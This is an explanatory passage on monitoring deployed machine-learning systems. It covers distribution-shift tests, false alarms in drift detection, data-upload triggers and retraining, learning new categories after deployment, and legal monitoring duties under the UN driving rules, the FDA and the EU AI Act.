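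The formula gives optimistic results in an emergency, because one cause can trigger many alarms at once. Smoke in the warehouse would stop every robot within minutes. Similarly, during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its employees could answer promptly.

Speed makes handover harder still. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 metres per second, so if a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation and take control, the car travels about 145 metres in that time. Handover therefore works better for roadworks that are visible from far away than for an animal that runs into the road.

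People also can't catch a cat labeled "box" with 97% confidence, because that image never reaches them. An operator can partly correct for this by having someone review a random sample. If the reviewer checks 100 of each shift's 10,000 images and the network mislabels 2% of images, the reviewer will find about two errors per shift. But if one image in 10,000 shows a cat, the reviewer will see one only about every 100 shifts.

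### Staged release and rollback

Developers can run a new version alongside the old one without using its outputs, then release it to a small part of the fleet, and extend the release only if the results are good. This works well for common faults, but a failure that happens once in 260,000 trips, like Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the autumn, has less than a 4% chance of occurring in a trial of 10,000 trips. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need about 780,000 trips, or roughly a week and a half of driving for its entire fleet.

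If a new version causes trouble, the operator can go back to the old one. This is simple because the old version's weights are frozen, so it will compute exactly what it did before. Rollback removes faults that the new version introduced, but it doesn't help when the world has changed, since the old version wasn't trained on the new conditions either.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

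A difference too small to notice in one image can become obvious across a thousand. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect a shift using two-sample tests, which check whether a batch of new inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution as a set of familiar ones.

Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so the method first reduces each image to a few numbers. The classifier's own output probabilities worked best overall. For each label, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks for the largest gap between the two batches:

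$$Z = \max_z\,|F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

Here $F_p(z)$ is the share of familiar images for which the output is at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ is the same share among new images. If 20% of familiar images but 35% of new ones have a "box" probability of at most one half, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. Three labels require three tests, each of which could raise a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the method raises an alarm only if a p-value falls below 5%/3, or about 1.7%.

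To see why batches help, suppose that some score follows a bell curve and that a new camera shifts it by 0.2 standard deviations. For single images, the AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than guessing. The mean of $n$ independent images, however, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift moves it by $0.2\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. For 1,000 images this is 6.3, which chance would almost never produce. But the robot has acted on all 1,000 images by then, which takes it about 48 minutes. If the camera records ten nearly identical pictures of each scene, the 1,000 images are worth only about 100 independent ones, and the shift amounts to just two standard errors.

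Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating them or removing many examples of one class. These are the shares of cases in which it detected the shift:

| Shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
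| Any size, affecting 10% of images | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

The main weakness of batch tests, as the last row shows, is that familiar images dilute the unfamiliar ones. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a cat, and cats score three standard deviations higher than familiar images. The mean score then rises by only 0.0003 standard deviations. To detect this 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would need about 120 million images, or 12,000 shifts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reports that a test for changes in subgroups likewise becomes less sensitive as the affected subgroup gets rarer.

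Testing images in batches can work well when every image has changed. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a network on one collection of aerial drone photographs and tested it on another with the same kinds of scenes. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six detectors that judged one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. One batch test consistently detected the change from 16 images, while others needed larger batches. The measured computing times exclude the wait for a batch to fill, which is over a minute for 64 images arriving at one per second.

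An alarm also doesn't show whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. Their shift test correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The shift test even detected a difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

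To find out whether a shift matters, they trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones and picked out the images it most confidently classified as new. If people label these and the original network gets many of them wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Without labels, the tests would also miss a concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs don't.

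### Testing every day

If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 30 separate days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. In practice, false alarms can be much more frequent. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. One of the

 measures tested was the population stability index, which is common in industry. It compares the shares of old and new data in each bar of a histogram, and a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 records a day, the index triggered an alarm on all 30 days.

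The reason is mostly chance. With ten bars and a large reference set, random variation alone gives the index an average of about 0.18 (9/50) for a batch of 50 records and 0.045 for a batch of 200. At 200 records, Singh counted fewer than two false alarms in 30 days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm at every batch size. Singh also says that stricter thresholds substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without them, which makes the claim doubtful.

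Operators can instead use a sequential test, which accumulates evidence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves such a limit and a bound on the delay in detecting a shift. If the shift is present from the start, halving its size roughly quadruples the bound. The test also takes longer to react if the data is stable for a while first. This effect was small on artificial data in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), where the typical delay grew by 2.2 to 3.8 rounds of testing each time the stable period became about 2.7 times as long.

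### Collecting failures and retraining

Operators usually fix a known failure by collecting similar cases, labeling them and training a new version. A large fleet of vehicles records far more than anyone can store or label, so each vehicle needs rules for deciding what to upload. Obvious triggers are a collision, hard braking or a human taking over. Others are contradictions, such as when the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described 221 triggers that the company had used to collect driving videos.

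Sinha and colleagues argue that uploading data only after an incident isn't enough. A robot as a whole must hardly ever fail, even if its networks often make mistakes. Most mistakes therefore have no visible consequence, and operators who upload data only after incidents miss them.

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots meets 1,000 cats in a year. In 600 cases, the laser contradicts the network, and the robot uploads the images. In the other 400, the network labels the cat "box", but the cat wanders off before the robot gets near it, so nothing is uploaded. After retraining, the network recognises cats like the first 600, and the number of uploads falls almost to zero. The operator might conclude that the problem is solved, although the network could still be mislabelling cats like the other 400. Uploading some random images as well would show whether it is, but slowly, because few of them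 would contain cats.

Collecting more data during use doesn't always fix even the failures that the operator knows about. Sinha and colleagues warn that simply adding this data to the training set may leave misleading correlations in place. They also describe a household robot trained to maximise its average performance on ten tasks. It may get worse at sweeping because getting better at loading dishwashers raises the average more, which would disappoint a customer who mainly wants it to sweep. They suggest grouping data by place, task or conditions and training for good performance in every group.

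Retraining takes time too. Waymo's update for freeway construction zones took six weeks to reach all the affected cars.

### Learning a new category on the job

A system that could ask for the name of each unfamiliar object wouldn't have to wait for the next version. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built one for images. It uses a large pretrained network, whose weights stay frozen, to turn each image into a list of features $z$. Like other distance-based detectors, it compares these with the average $\mu$ for each category. If the image is too far from all the well-known categories, the system requests a label and updates the average for that category:

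$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{n\mu + z}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples it has already seen. Because each category has its own average, learning about cats doesn't overwrite anything about boxes, so the method avoids catastrophic forgetting. After 30 updates, the category counts as learned.

Kaymak and colleagues trained the system on half of the categories in each of three image collections. They then showed it a random stream of images from all the categories, 50 from each.

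| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 96.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Same method, all categories learned at once | 97.0% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| F-score for detecting new categories | 75.7% | 79.7% | 80.6% |

The F-score combines the share of new images that the system detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers chose thresholds that made the two shares similar, so the system missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the new images, and a similar share of its label requests were for familiar images. Its accuracy was still high because it had many chances to detect each category. If a warehouse has only one cat and the network confuses it with a box, the system may never request a label for it.

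The system gets better at noticing a category once it has seen a few examples, so the first detection is especially valuable. When it used its partly learned averages to recognise further images of the same categories, the F-score on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.5% to 79.7%.

Several conditions of the experiment were favourable. The labels came from the collections, so they were always correct and immediate. Half of the stream came from new categories, whereas if only one image in 10,000 were new, most of a detector's requests would be for boxes. The pretrained network may also have been trained on many of the "new" objects. With a smaller network whose developers had removed similar categories from its training data, the average F-score was 66% instead of 79%, and the average accuracy was 67% instead of 88%. Part of that drop may be due to the network's size.

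### Legal duties to monitor

Regulators increasingly require companies to monitor their systems after release. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules include continuous monitoring and data recording and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the draft, as described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to improve their list of hazards. The duty to investigate has the same gap as an upload trigger, because a car that misreads a sign without consequences may leave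 nothing to investigate.

For medical software, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal statistical tests of the inputs and their relation to the correct answers. Testing that relation requires outcomes, which hospitals may not learn until much later. If monitoring shows that a product needs retraining, an FDA change control plan can allow the update without a new application.

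The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both developers and users to monitor "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Organisations that use a system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The people who oversee it must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, but the Act doesn't prescribe a novelty detector or any particular statistical test.

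These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
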